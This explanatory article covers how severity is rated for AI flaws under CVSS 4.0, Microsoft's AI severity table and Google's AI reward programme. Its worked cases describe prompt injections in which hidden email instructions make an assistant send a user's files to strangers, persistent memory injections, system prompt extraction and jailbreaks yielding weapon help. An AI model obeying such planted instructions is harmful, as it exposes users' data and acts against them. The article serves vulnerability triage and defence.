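# How severity is rated for AI system flaws and jailbreaks

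## What a severity rating is and how CVSS produces one

A severity rating is a judgement of how bad a flaw in a computer system would be if somebody exploited it. It can be a number, a named band such as Low or Critical, or both. Software companies have rated security flaws this way since the mid-2000s, mostly with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns a description of a flaw into a score from 0 to 10. AI systems have introduced new kinds of flaws, and by late 2026 Microsoft, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and two industry bodies had published or drafted their own schemes for rating them.

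Suppose a triage team, which reads incoming reports and decides what to do about each, receives two. The first concerns an assistant with access to a user's mailbox and documents. Somebody sends the user an email containing a hidden instruction. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant follows the instruction and emails the user's files to a stranger. In the second report, a certain prompt gets a public chatbot to answer questions that its developer trained it to refuse.

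The mailbox case is a prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it reads, against the interest of its user or operator. The user is the victim, and the attacker doesn't need to open the assistant. The chatbot case is a jailbreak, in which the attacker is the user, who gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Any harm falls on someone outside the conversation.

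For each report, the team has to separate severity from likelihood and priority, which people often fold into it. Likelihood is how probable it is that anyone will exploit the flaw, and priority is how soon the team should act. If the injection works only in a mail program with a few hundred users, and only the person who reported it knows about it, its severity is still high but its likelihood is low. The jailbreak may be all over a web forum and certainly in use, but its severity is low if it produces nothing worse than crude jokes. Which to fix first depends on both severity and likelihood, and also on factors such as how long a fix takes and whether a simple stopgap exists. Security people usually use "risk" to mean severity and likelihood taken together.

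### What the analyst fills in

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a US non-profit, owns CVSS and released the current version, 4.0, on 1 November 2023. According to *All about CVSS* by the security company Kaspersky, almost every vulnerability in the major public registries has a CVSS assessment.

An analyst who scores a flaw makes eleven choices, each from a short list of values. These are the Base metrics. Five describe how an attack works and six describe what it damages. FIRST, in *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the official specification, defines them along these lines:

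| Base metric | Values, most severe first | What the analyst judges |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | How far away the attacker can be |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low, High | Whether the attacker has to get round built-in defences |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None, Present | Whether success depends on circumstances outside the attacker's control |
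| Privileges Required (PR) | None, Low, High | How much access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User Interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | Whether another person has to take part, and how consciously |
| Impact on the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High, Low, None, for each of the three | How much confidentiality, integrity and availability the flawed system loses |
| Impact on subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | High, Low, None, for each of the three | The same three losses in other systems that the attack reaches |

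Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements are easy to confuse, and version 3.1 treated them as a single metric. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that they were split because defeating a memory protection takes far more engineering than repeating an attack until the timing works, yet version 3.1 lowered the score equally for both. Complexity now covers defences built to stop attackers, and Requirements covers conditions that hinder an attack but weren't created for that purpose. Neither metric measures how hard the flaw was to find, because FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly.

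The impact metrics cover the three things that computer security traditionally protects. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can access the information in a system, integrity means that nobody can alter its data without permission, and availability means that legitimate users can reach the service when they need it. An analyst chooses High for a total loss, and also for a partial loss with direct and serious consequences, such as the theft of one administrator's password. "Subsequent" systems are those beyond the flawed one. Deciding where the flawed system ends takes some judgement. For example, a database that serves only one smart speaker counts as part of the speaker, so analysts score damage to it as an impact on the vulnerable system.

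FIRST says the Base score measures severity, not risk, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database says the same in *Vulnerability Metrics*. This is true in that the Base metrics leave out anything that changes over time or between sites. It is less true if severity means only how bad the outcome would be, because the score already includes some likelihood. Five of the eleven choices are about how easily an attack succeeds, and FIRST treats network attacks as the most severe kind because more people are in a position to launch them.

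### From the choices to a number

The eleven choices make up a vector string, a line of abbreviations that travels with the score so that others can check it. FIRST works through an ordinary case in its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, published in January 2026. The flaw is in a network device and lets an attacker take complete control of it:

The half of the vector that describes the attack is `AV:N/AC:L/AT:N/PR:N/UI:N`. This means an attacker can work over the network and doesn't need to beat special defences, wait for particular conditions, have an account, or rely on anyone else's actions.

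The half that describes the damage is `VC:H/VI:H/VA:H/SC:N/SI:N/SA:N`. It means the device loses all of its confidentiality, integrity and availability, and no other system is affected. The independent guide *v3.1 vs v4.0* gives the same string in its own, unofficial assessment of a flaw in Confluence, a company wiki program.

FIRST gives this vector a score of 9.3. In version 3.1, each value had a number, and a formula combined these numbers into a score, as Sophos, another security company, explains in *Prioritizing patching*. Version 4.0 starts from expert opinion instead. There are about 15 million possible vectors, counting the optional metrics described below, but only 101 possible scores, so the volunteers who maintain CVSS first sorted the vectors into 270 sets, each containing vectors of roughly equal severity. Experts then compared the sets with one another, and the Elo algorithm,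 which ranks chess players from their game results, used those comparisons to rank the sets from least to most severe.

FIRST next divided the ranking into severity bands. It wanted Low, Medium, High and Critical to mean about what they had meant in version 3, so it asked its working group of more than thirty people to mark the boundaries, and averaged the answers of the five who did. Low runs from 0.1 to 3.9, Medium from 4.0 to 6.9, High from 7.0 to 8.9 and Critical from 9.0 to 10.0, with None for 0.0. FIRST then spread the sets in each band over the scores available in that band. The result is very close to an ordinal scale, which gives an order but not equal distances between scores. A flaw scored 8.0 ranks above one scored 4.0, but it is not necessarily twice as severe.

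To score a particular vector, the calculator first works out which of the 270 sets it belongs to. It does this with a handful of questions, each covering a few metrics and each with two to five possible levels (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 gives the 270). For the network device the answers go like this:

- Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction are all at their worst value, which is the top level.
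- Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements are at their worst too, again the top level.
- Confidentiality and integrity losses are both High, and the calculator assumes, since nobody has told it otherwise, that the owner cares a great deal about both. Top level.
- No subsequent system suffers a High loss, which is the lowest level.
- Nobody has supplied information about real attacks, so the calculator assumes that they are happening. Top level.

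A lookup table holds one score for each set, which is the score of its most severe vector. Milder vectors in the set score slightly lower, in proportion to how many steps they are below the most severe one and how much lower the next set scores. The network device is slightly milder than the most severe vector in its set, which has Low losses in subsequent systems where the device has None. But the question about subsequent systems has no lower level, so the calculator ignores the difference and the device keeps the full 9.3, which is rated Critical.

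### Threat and Environmental metrics

A vendor's score is meant to be a starting point, which the organisation that runs the software can adjust using two further groups of metrics, Threat and Environmental. FIRST labels each score by the metrics it includes: CVSS-B for Base alone, CVSS-BT for Base and Threat, CVSS-BE for Base and Environmental, and CVSS-BTE for all three.

The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity. Its values are Attacked (somebody has tried to exploit the flaw, or a tool that makes it easy is available), Proof-of-Concept (demonstration code is public, but no attacks or such tools are known), and Unreported. Leaving the metric blank gives the same score as choosing Attacked. This default is pessimistic, since according to FIRST only three to five per cent of catalogued vulnerabilities have known exploits.

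In the Environmental group, three Security Requirements record how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the affected machine matter to the organisation. FIRST gives the screen that shows the menu in a staff cafeteria as an example of a machine that matters little. The group's Modified Base metrics let the analyst replace any of the vendor's eleven choices to fit the local set-up. A fourth group, Supplemental, adds notes on such things as how hard recovery would be, and has no effect on the score.

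With these adjustments, FIRST's score for the network device falls from 9.3 (Critical) to 8.7 (High) if a firewall means the attacker must already be on a neighbouring network. If administrators can reach the device only from a console, the score is 8.6. The last two scores are close because both cases belong to the same one of the 270 sets.

FIRST then adds protections one at a time. With the firewall and a system that blocks known attack traffic, the device scores 7.7. Accounting for the fact that the machine is not always running changes Attack Requirements from None to Present, but the score stays at 7.7. FIRST wanted every change of a value to move the score by at least 0.1 "where possible". It isn't possible here because Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements are scored together on only two levels, so once either is at its less severe value, the other no longer affects the score.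 FIRST created Attack Requirements to tell two kinds of difficulty apart, yet it has no effect on the score when both are present. The vector string still records it, so the string is worth reading along with the score.

Restricting access to administrators brings the score to 7.3. If the only known exploit is a proof of concept, it drops to 6.4, or Medium. In the lowest-scoring of FIRST's examples, the user has to take deliberate steps and controls cut each of the three losses to Low. The same flaw then scores 1.0, or 0.1 if nobody has reported an exploit. FIRST lets each organisation decide which protections justify which change, so two careful analysts could reach noticeably different scores.

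Most readers see only Base scores, because NVD, the database most of them consult, publishes those and leaves the other metrics to its users. When information is missing, NVD assumes the worst case, and it says it will give a 10.0 to a vulnerability whose vendor discloses no details. A published CVSS score therefore often describes the worst reasonable case, in which the machine has no protection and the attacker has a working exploit.

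### Harm that falls outside the system

The injection report is fairly easy to score under this scheme. The attacker works over the network and needs no account on the victim's system. The user only asks for a summary, which counts as Passive interaction. The attacker obtains the user's files, so the loss of confidentiality is serious. An analyst might be unsure whether the mailbox is part of the assistant or a subsequent system. The language model may also follow the hidden instruction on one attempt and ignore it on the next. FIRST excludes the number of attempts from Attack Complexity, so the closest fit for this inconsistency is Attack Requirements, whose definition allows for attacks that succeed only some of the time. Such questions are common in scoring, and the analyst can still produce a vector.

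The jailbreak report's first metrics also point toward a high score. The attacker is remote and needs no one else's help, and FIRST does not generally count an account that anybody can open for themselves as a privilege. But the chatbot has revealed nobody's private data, no file has changed, and the service is still running for everyone else. All six impact metrics are therefore None, and the score is 0.0.

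The arguments for a higher rating are weak. FIRST's wording for a High integrity loss includes "a complete loss of protection", which arguably describes a model that has stopped refusing. But FIRST defines an integrity impact as unauthorised modification of a system's data, and the jailbreak modifies none. One could also call the forbidden answer restricted information and its release a breach of confidentiality. The more important objection to both arguments is that the choice between Low and High depends on how serious the loss is for the system, while the harm from a dangerous answer falls on other people.

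The Environmental group in CVSS includes a value called Safety, for cases where exploitation could predictably cause at least a major injury. FIRST ties this value to flaws that damage the integrity or availability of the vulnerable system, as when an attacker tampers with a medical pump and it delivers the wrong dose. A jailbroken chatbot does not malfunction in that sense, and the injury depends on what a reader later chooses to do. Only the organisation running the software can set the Safety value, and FIRST lists "life or property threatened" among the factors that organisations must weigh for themselves, outside CVSS. So a jailbreak that yields insults gets the same Base score as one that yields usable instructions for a weapon.

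## Microsoft's severity table for AI vulnerabilities

Microsoft's severity table for AI vulnerabilities covers attacks that do security damage, such as stealing another person's data. The Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, matches each report to a row in the table. The row gives the severity as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low. Microsoft handles chatbot jailbreaks separately and gives them no severity rating, whereas CVSS scores them 0.0.

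### From the older bug bars to an AI table

Microsoft's engineers call this kind of table a bug bar. Andrew Paverd, a research manager at the company, said in The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Hunting for AI Bug Bounty* (2024) that a programme that pays for bug reports first needs a clear definition of a bug. The bug bar provides that definition and a common language for describing what a flaw affects and how severe it is.

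Microsoft's older bug bars cover ordinary software. The *SDL Security Bug Bar (Sample)* lets a Critical server flaw drop to Important if the attack needs a user to do something (SDL is the Security Development Lifecycle, the company's procedure for building secure software). The AI table has the same reduction. Under Microsoft's bar for Windows, if a flaw can do more damage because of something Windows does by design, MSRC rates it by the greater damage. The same reasoning suits AI assistants, because a hidden instruction in an email does harm only if the assistant can, by design, read files and send messages.

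Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a supplement to the SDL bar for a Microsoft working group on AI engineering. They described threats to machine learning such as corrupted training data, copied models, and a self-driving car that runs a stop sign because of the colour of the light shining on it. Their page now refers readers to the MSRC table for severity levels.

MSRC published that table in August 2023. In the announcement, Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, the company presented it as an addition to the existing bars, so ordinary flaws in an AI product stay where they were. If an attacker copies a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) out of a badly configured storage account, MSRC treats this as Information Disclosure, an old category. If the attacker changes the stored weights, it is Tampering. The new table was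 for attacks that work through the model itself, and it had three families:

- Inference manipulation, in which the attacker changes the model's response to particular requests and leaves the model as it was.
- Model manipulation, in which the attacker interferes with training, for instance by altering the training code or data.
- Inferential information disclosure, in which the attacker uses the model's responses to work out something about its training data, its weights or other people's inputs.

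The current version, Microsoft's *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, has only two of these families, because Microsoft removed model manipulation. Under the 2023 rules, a researcher who reported poisoned training had to show that it changed the finished model. Severity depended on how people used that model. Microsoft gave higher ratings if the poisoning could affect other users, and treated it as out of scope if it affected only the attacker. Microsoft stopped offering awards for model manipulation on 16 September 2025, to match the table, according to the revision history of its *Copilot Bounty Program*. Researchers can still report poisoned training data, but MSRC would have to rate it under an older category such as Tampering, or use the discretion it reserves for anything the table doesn't list.

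### What decides the rating

The rating for inference manipulation depends on what the attacker gains from the changed response. The main type is prompt injection. In 2023 Microsoft called it "command injection" to make clear that getting text into a prompt is a flaw only if the model then behaves quite differently. Microsoft now uses the usual name, and its definition requires "a specific security impact". The other type, input perturbation, means altering a valid input so that the model makes a mistake, such as changing an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Both types have the same ratings.

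For inferential information disclosure, the rating depends on how sensitive the information is. Microsoft takes its four sensitivity classes from its bug bar for online services. Exposing Highly Confidential information, such as payment data, customer data or software tokens, would do significant business harm to the company or its shareholders, partners or customers. Exposing Confidential information, such as confidential source code, would do moderate business harm. General data, such as a zip code that isn't linked to a person, is internal but less sensitive. Public data, such as open source code, can be read by anyone.

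The current ratings fit into one table. The last five rows give the class of data that leads to each band.

| Type of flaw | Critical | Important | Moderate | Low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection or input perturbation that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions for them | No user interaction | Some user interaction | – | – |
| Model theft (inferring or extracting the architecture or weights) | Highly Confidential, Confidential | General | – | Public |
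| Training data reconstruction (recovering individual records) | – | Highly Confidential, Confidential | General | Public |
| Attribute inference (filling in an unknown detail of a record) | – | Highly Confidential, Confidential | General | Public |
| Membership inference (learning whether a record was in the training data) and property inference (learning facts about the data as a whole) | – | – | Highly Confidential, Confidential | General, Public |
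| Input extraction (recovering what other users typed) | – | Highly Confidential, Confidential | – | General, Public |

The table has no row for system prompt extraction. A system prompt is the standing set of instructions that an operator gives a model. In 2023 Microsoft listed its extraction as a vulnerability, with a severity that depended on how sensitive the prompt was. Microsoft now says that extracting one "is not considered to be a vulnerability", although a column heading in the table still refers to the classification of system prompts. Researchers still report it. According to *Copilot and Prompt Injection*, by the security vendor TecnetOne, the engineer John Russell reported four problems in Copilot, one of which exposed the system prompt, and Microsoft answered that none of them met its criteria. An operator who puts a password in a system prompt therefore can't expect Microsoft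 to rate the leak as a flaw in the model under this table.

The table is easy to read, but its two families can rate the same attack differently. Suppose an attacker sends a chatbot a crafted message and gets back something another user typed to it, without that user doing anything. As input extraction, this is Important at most, and Low if what the user typed was General. As a prompt injection that steals another user's data with no interaction, it is Critical regardless of how sensitive the data was. Microsoft doesn't say which row takes precedence.

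The table rates membership inference no higher than Moderate, which is also debatable. Learning that someone's record is in a training set reveals their diagnosis if the set contains only patients with one disease, though it reveals little if the set is a sample of newspaper readers. None of the ratings depends on how many people are affected.

The severity cell is empty for an injection that only changes what the model says, and Microsoft states in a note above the table that it assesses content-related issues separately. This is probably the most important change since 2023, when Microsoft said it would assign higher severity if other users saw the manipulated response or if somebody used it to make decisions affecting them. For example, a hidden instruction could make an assistant give the wrong bank account when it summarises an invoice. No data leaves the company and the assistant makes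 no payment itself, but an accountant relying on the summary pays the wrong account. In 2023 this would have counted toward a higher rating, but the current table has no clear rating for it.

### Three reports

A report about the mailbox assistant that sends its user's files to a stranger falls under inference manipulation, because the attacker changes the response to one request without changing the model. The vulnerability type is prompt injection. Because the attacker obtains another user's data, the severity is either Critical or Important, depending on the user interaction involved.

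Microsoft illustrates the two cases with "zero click" and "one or more clicks". The victim here clicked on nothing the attacker sent, but the theft could not happen until the victim asked for a summary of the day's mail. CVSS 4.0 would count that as Passive interaction, which suggests Important. But summarising mail is what the assistant is for, and the victim did nothing a careful person would avoid, which suggests Critical. The people who found EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, called it zero-click.

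In March 2026, Microsoft rated a related flaw in the same product, CVE-2026-26133, as Important. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026), hidden instructions in files or emails could alter Copilot's summaries, which might disclose information or lead readers into harmful actions. STAR Labs' *M365 Copilot* (2026), a security company's page of advisory data, lists Microsoft's rating with a CVSS 3.1 score of 7.1 and a vector that marks user interaction as required. In separate fields for likelihood, the page lists the flaw as not exploited and gives Microsoft's assessment that exploitation was "Less Likely".

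The Important rating covers a wide range of flaws. The security firm Varonis found a Copilot flaw that needed one click from the victim, as reported in TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*. An attacker could then collect passwords and files from any email and storage accounts the victim had connected, and leave instructions in Copilot's long-term memory that survived a password change. Microsoft scored the flaw 8.8 and fixed it. Under the table's wording, needing one click makes it Important, the same rating as the flaw scored 7.1, and the table has no place to record that the attacker's instructions persist.

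The analyst then has to consider "the ease of exploitation", which MSRC takes into account for both the AI and online services tables. Microsoft doesn't define the term for AI systems or say how far it can move a rating. Suppose the mailbox assistant obeys the hidden instruction in one attempt out of twenty. One analyst might lower the rating for that, while another might leave it alone because an attacker can easily send twenty emails. Analysts also risk counting ease of exploitation twice, since the distinction between no clicks and one click already reflects it. A reader who disagrees with a CVSS score can look at the vector and see which choice caused the difference. Microsoft's severity band has no such record unless MSRC also publishes a CVSS vector.

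Microsoft may have settled some of these questions internally. It worked with NetSPI, a security testing company, on a framework for testing its AI products, because the published categories defined the threats but gave testers no standard for measuring them. Daniel Moore, the Microsoft engineer responsible, said that without structured criteria testers could not establish scope or severity. NetSPI reports finding 126 vulnerabilities in 28 tests with the framework, though it has an obvious interest in making the framework look effective.

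For the second report, suppose Microsoft has trained a support assistant on old customer tickets, and a researcher says it will reproduce passages from them. The researcher used only the normal chat window, so this is inferential information disclosure of the training data reconstruction type. Microsoft lists customer data as an example of Highly Confidential data, so the rating is Important.

The rating could easily be lower. Language models invent plausible text, so somebody has to establish that the passages are real. MSRC can check them against the training data, but an attacker can't, and Microsoft recognises flaws of this family only if an attacker can reach a "sufficient level of confidence or accuracy", for which it gives no figure. If the researcher can show only that a particular customer's ticket was in the training data, the flaw counts as membership inference and the rating falls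 to Moderate. The rating also falls to Moderate if the recovered passages contain nothing more sensitive than General data, such as zip codes without names. Somebody also has to decide whether to classify the training set by its most sensitive record or by the records that were recovered. The table's notes refer to the classification of the training data, which seems to favour the first reading, but the online services bar refers to "the data that could be accessed", which favours the second.

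In the third report, a user has jailbroken a Microsoft chatbot to get detailed help with a chemical weapon. The user saw no one else's data and took no action in anyone else's name. Only the chatbot's output changed, so the report gets no severity band and goes to the people who handle content-related issues.

### Content-related issues

Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own products to find weaknesses, makes a similar division in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). It sorts the impacts of an attack into security, such as stolen or altered data, and safety, which covers illegal and harmful content. The team develops the safety categories with Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI.

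The list for outside researchers has eleven categories, ranging from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material to hate speech, election misinformation and bad language. MSRC accepts reports through its usual portal, where the researcher chooses "AI derived harm" as the impact. Reports of child sexual abuse material must go through separate channels. Microsoft then classifies each issue as In Scope or Out of Scope for investigation, "without severity ratings". It looks mainly at finished public services, and also considers how deep the model's answer went, whether the information was available elsewhere, and how the user interacted with the model.

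The CBRN category covers only information that is "not readily available publicly". The Malicious Uses category covers content that significantly reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to do harm, which is close to what other schemes call capability gain. These criteria would help in rating a jailbreak, but Microsoft uses them to decide whether to look into a report and publishes nothing about how serious the reports it looks into are.

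A jailbreak that produces a workable route to a nerve agent and one that produces racial slurs can both end up In Scope, with no published difference between them. Applying Microsoft's data classes wouldn't help, because they measure harm to the business, its shareholders, its partners and its customers, and the people a weapon would hurt may be none of these.

There are two reasons to keep content out of the table. MSRC's analysts can reproduce a data leak and see whose files were exposed, but judging whether an answer would help someone make a weapon requires an expert such as a chemist. And if both kinds of report could be rated Critical, readers would assume that a Critical leak and a Critical jailbreak were equally bad, though nobody has compared them. Microsoft says the exclusion applies "at this stage" and invites reports that could shape later versions. The company belongs to the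 Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that produced a separate framework for rating jailbreaks.

These reasons explain why content shouldn't share a scale with data theft, but not why content has no scale at all. Whoever investigates the In Scope reports has to take them in some order, and if Microsoft ranks them internally, outside researchers can't see or dispute the ranking.

### From severity to bounty awards

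Severity directly affects how much Microsoft pays researchers who report flaws. The company opened its AI bounty programme in October 2023, and Microsoft (2023) listed the new severity classification among the things that led to it. The programme first covered the AI features of Bing search and now covers the consumer version of Copilot. Since February 2025, researchers have also been able to qualify under the online services bug bar, a change announced in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (Microsoft, 2025). That month, the company began paying for Moderate flaws as well as Important and Critical ones.

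An award depends on the type of flaw, its severity, and whether the report is complete. Microsoft currently pays these amounts for the two AI families, with ordinary Information Disclosure for comparison:

| Severity | Either AI family, complete report | Either AI family, not complete | Information Disclosure, complete report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Critical | $8,000 | $800 | $12,000 |
| Important | $4,000 | $400 | $6,000 |
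| Moderate | $1,000 | $100 | $2,000 |
| Low | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Awards vary widely within the same severity band. A Critical code injection earns up to $30,000, nearly four times as much as a Critical prompt injection. If a submission qualifies for more than one award, Microsoft pays only the highest, so a researcher whose prompt injection leaks data has a reason to argue that it is also Information Disclosure. For the mailbox assistant, the award for a complete report differs by $4,000 depending on whether asking for a summary counts as interaction, which is unsettled.

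Microsoft replaced its grades of report quality with a test of completeness on 20 October 2026, according to *Example Report Submissions to the MSRC*. Before then, a low-quality report of a Critical prompt injection still earned $2,000, according to an earlier version of the programme page. An incomplete report of the same flaw now earns $800. Severity therefore counts for less than it did when a report is poor, and an incomplete report of a Critical flaw now earns less than a complete report of a Moderate one.

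The terms have been narrower for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for work accounts, which reads company mail and documents. Microsoft ran a separate programme for it from 17 February to 18 March 2026, open only to participants in a hacking event called Zero Day Quest, and paid only for Critical and Important flaws. Microsoft now also pays for some research that no named programme covers. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, those payments came to more than $800,000, out of a total of over $20 million in the past year.

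In line with the table, the consumer Copilot programme normally pays nothing for an injection that affects only the person who carries it out, a leaked system prompt, or any content-related issue. Researchers who find a flaw in an OpenAI model must report it to OpenAI. The chemical weapon jailbreak therefore earns nothing under this programme, while a complete report of a prompt injection that leaks one user's files earns at least $4,000.

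## Google's AI reward categories and product tiers

Microsoft rates a flaw's severity and then looks up the reward, whereas Google sets the reward directly. Google's AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP) sorts each report into one of eight categories, and the category and the affected product together determine the amount, which is the closest thing to a severity rating that a researcher gets.

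Kotsovinos and Flynn announced Google's AI bug bounty programme on 6 October 2025 in *How we're securing the AI frontier*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, the programme covers flaws in which interacting with a language model or other generative system is an integral part of the attack. Google runs separate bounties for ordinary flaws in its web services, and its Chrome bounty has its own categories for problems in AI features.

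### Eight categories and three tiers

Google labels the categories S1, S2 and A1 to A6, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* identifies S1 as the most serious. The letters presumably stand for security and abuse, because the programme combines two formerly separate reward tables. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* define an abuse risk as a product feature that can do unexpected damage when somebody uses it in an unexpected way. One example is flooding a Google Maps listing with fake reviews.

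The descriptions and the first two amounts below come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The other amounts come from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*.

| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S1, rogue actions | Changes the victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
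| S2, sensitive data exfiltration | Leaks sensitive information without the user's approval | $15,000 |
| A1, phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code on a Google-branded page that other people see, with no warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |
| A2, model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| A3, context manipulation | Persistently manipulates the victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
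| A4, access control bypass | Gets data out past a control that should block it | Under $5,000 |
| A5, unauthorised product use | Switches on server-side features without permission | Under $5,000 |
| A6, cross-user denial of service | Persistently stops the service for somebody else | Under $5,000 |

These amounts are for flagship products, which are the AI features in Google Search, the Gemini apps, and core Workspace applications such as Gmail, Drive and Calendar. The standard tier includes AI Studio (where developers try out Google's models), Jules (a coding agent), and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI integrations make up a third tier, called "other".

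A rogue action in a standard product earns up to $15,000. Data exfiltration earns up to $15,000 in flagship and standard products, and up to $10,000 in the "other" tier. Google's maximum reward is therefore a third higher for a rogue action than for data exfiltration in a flagship product such as Gmail, but the same for both in a standard product such as Jules. The smallest cash reward is $100, for denial of service in a standard product, according to VPNHub's *Google launches AI vulnerability reward program*.

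Unlike Microsoft's table, Google's has a category that covers attacks that persist. An instruction that stays in an assistant's memory and affects later conversations fits context manipulation. But if the same attack also steals files, the category for stolen data pays three times as much, and the persistence probably doesn't increase the reward.

### Working out a reward

If the mailbox assistant that sends its user's files to a stranger were a Gmail feature, it would fall in the flagship tier. The obvious category would be S2, worth $15,000, because the assistant leaked sensitive data without the user's approval.

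The researcher could argue for S1 because the assistant sent a message the user never wrote, which changes the state of the account and has a clear security impact. SecurityWeek quotes Google as promising that a single panel will review all rewards and pay the highest one possible across the abuse and security tables. If the panel also pays the higher reward when choosing between S1 and S2, the base reward is $20,000.

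The AI programme then adjusts the reward for the quality of the report, using the same multipliers as Google's other bounties. Google's rules for its web services define three grades. A good report describes the flaw accurately, shows how to reproduce it reliably and explains its impact. An exceptional report also proposes a fix or mitigation and analyses the root cause. Anything short of good counts as low quality.

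| Report quality | Multiplier | Reward if S2 | Reward if S1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exceptional | 1.5 | $22,500 | $30,000 |
| Good | 1 | $15,000 | $20,000 |
| Low | 0.5 | $7,500 | $10,000 |

The user loses the same files in all six cases.

Google's launch announcement, as VPNHub quotes it, attributes the $30,000 maximum to "report quality and novelty bonus multipliers". The web services rules have no multiplier for novelty, and exceptional quality alone raises a $20,000 reward to $30,000. The nearest equivalent is a $1,000 bonus that the panel can award at its discretion. If the panel awarded it for a new kind of attack, an exceptional S2 report would earn $23,500. An exceptional S1 report would earn $31,000, above the announced maximum, so the novelty bonus in the announcement was probably something else.

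Of the four inputs, only the category is purely about severity. The product tier partly reflects severity, since a flaw in Gmail exposes more people and more private material than a flaw in an obscure feature, but it also reflects which products Google most wants researchers to examine. Novelty makes a report more useful to Google, which learns about a kind of attack it hadn't seen, but it doesn't make the flaw any worse for its victims.

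Google counts "demonstrated security impact" as part of report quality, which should depend only on the researcher's work, and judges that impact by what the report shows, not by what might be possible. In the same rules, Google tells researchers to report a flaw as soon as they find it, because the panel will consider its maximum impact, and says it often pays more when the reporter didn't realize how serious a flaw was. A researcher who proves that the assistant leaks one harmless file can't be sure whether Google will judge the flaw by what the report shows or by its maximum impact.

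The web services rules also lower the reward by a fixed step for each of these reasons: minor impact, a need for prior access, significant interaction by the victim, and an attack that is possible but, in Google's view, unexploitable in practice. In one of Google's examples, a flaw in a product from an acquired company works only after a million requests. The reward drops from $500 to $200, and an exceptional report then raises it to $300. If the panel treats AI reports the same way, a prompt injection that works on one attempt in twenty would earn less.

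### From the 2023 rules to the 2025 programme

Google published its first criteria for AI reports in October 2023, as an extension of its Abuse VRP (Google, 2023). They had five main categories: prompt attacks, training data extraction, model manipulation, adversarial perturbation (inputs that make a model give a badly wrong output) and model theft. These were kinds of attack, whereas the 2025 categories are mostly kinds of result.

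Many cases from Google's 2023 scope fit the new categories. Leaks of private records from training data now look like sensitive data exfiltration (S2). Poisoned training data, which plants a behaviour that an attacker can trigger later, qualified in 2023 only if somebody used the model's output to change a victim's account or data, so it would now be a rogue action. Extracting a system prompt qualified only if the prompt held sensitive information, and the same leak might now count as S2.

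Other cases that Google accepted in 2023 have no obvious place in the new categories. These include inputs that reliably made a security control misclassify something, and prompt injections into tools whose responses people used to make decisions directly affecting the victim. The invoice summary with the wrong bank account could have qualified under the prompt injection rule. It doesn't clearly fit any of the eight categories, because no account or data changes until an accountant acts on the summary. It also has no clear rating in Microsoft's current table. However, the categories in the press reports aren't a closed list, and Google's panel may still accept such a report.

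The old programme also calculated rewards differently. In October 2023 Google said that amounts depended on the severity of the attack scenario and the type of target. In the same sentence of the Abuse VRP rules, "severity" became "the impact and the probability", and Google used both in a table:

| Probability | High impact | Medium impact | Low impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | Up to $13,337 | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 |
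| Medium | $3,133.70 to $5,000 | $1,337 | $100 to $500 |
| Low | $1,337 | $100 to $500 | Public credit only |

Impact covered privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, along with the number of people at risk. Probability covered what the attacker needed beforehand, such as a victim's ID or device, and how likely the victim was to notice. Because rewards were based on risk, which combined impact and probability, rather than on severity alone, Google could pay $1,337 for a very damaging attack that would rarely succeed or a minor one that nearly always would.

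The 2025 table sets base rewards by category and product instead, so they are closer to a ranking by severity. The mailbox attack would probably have been rated high impact and high probability under the old rules, since the attacker needs only an email address and the victim sees nothing unusual. It would have earned at most $13,337, a little less than Google now pays for a good S2 report.

### Why jailbreaks earn nothing

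Google's AI reward programme excludes what the company calls content-related issues, including jailbreaks and alignment problems, in which a model behaves in ways its developers didn't intend. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine say that the programme also excludes prompt injections, while TechRadar lists them among the flaws it covers. Most of this disagreement arises because eligibility depends on what the injection does. Google pays if a hidden instruction makes Gemini delete a user's calendar, which is a rogue action, but not if it only makes Gemini insult the user, which is a content issue.

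Google asks people to report content problems through the feedback function inside each product, with details of the model and the context. A user who gets detailed help with a chemical weapon from Gemini would use the same channel as someone reporting a made-up fact. Google's reward table does not rank either report, whereas Microsoft sorts content reports into In Scope and Out of Scope for investigation.

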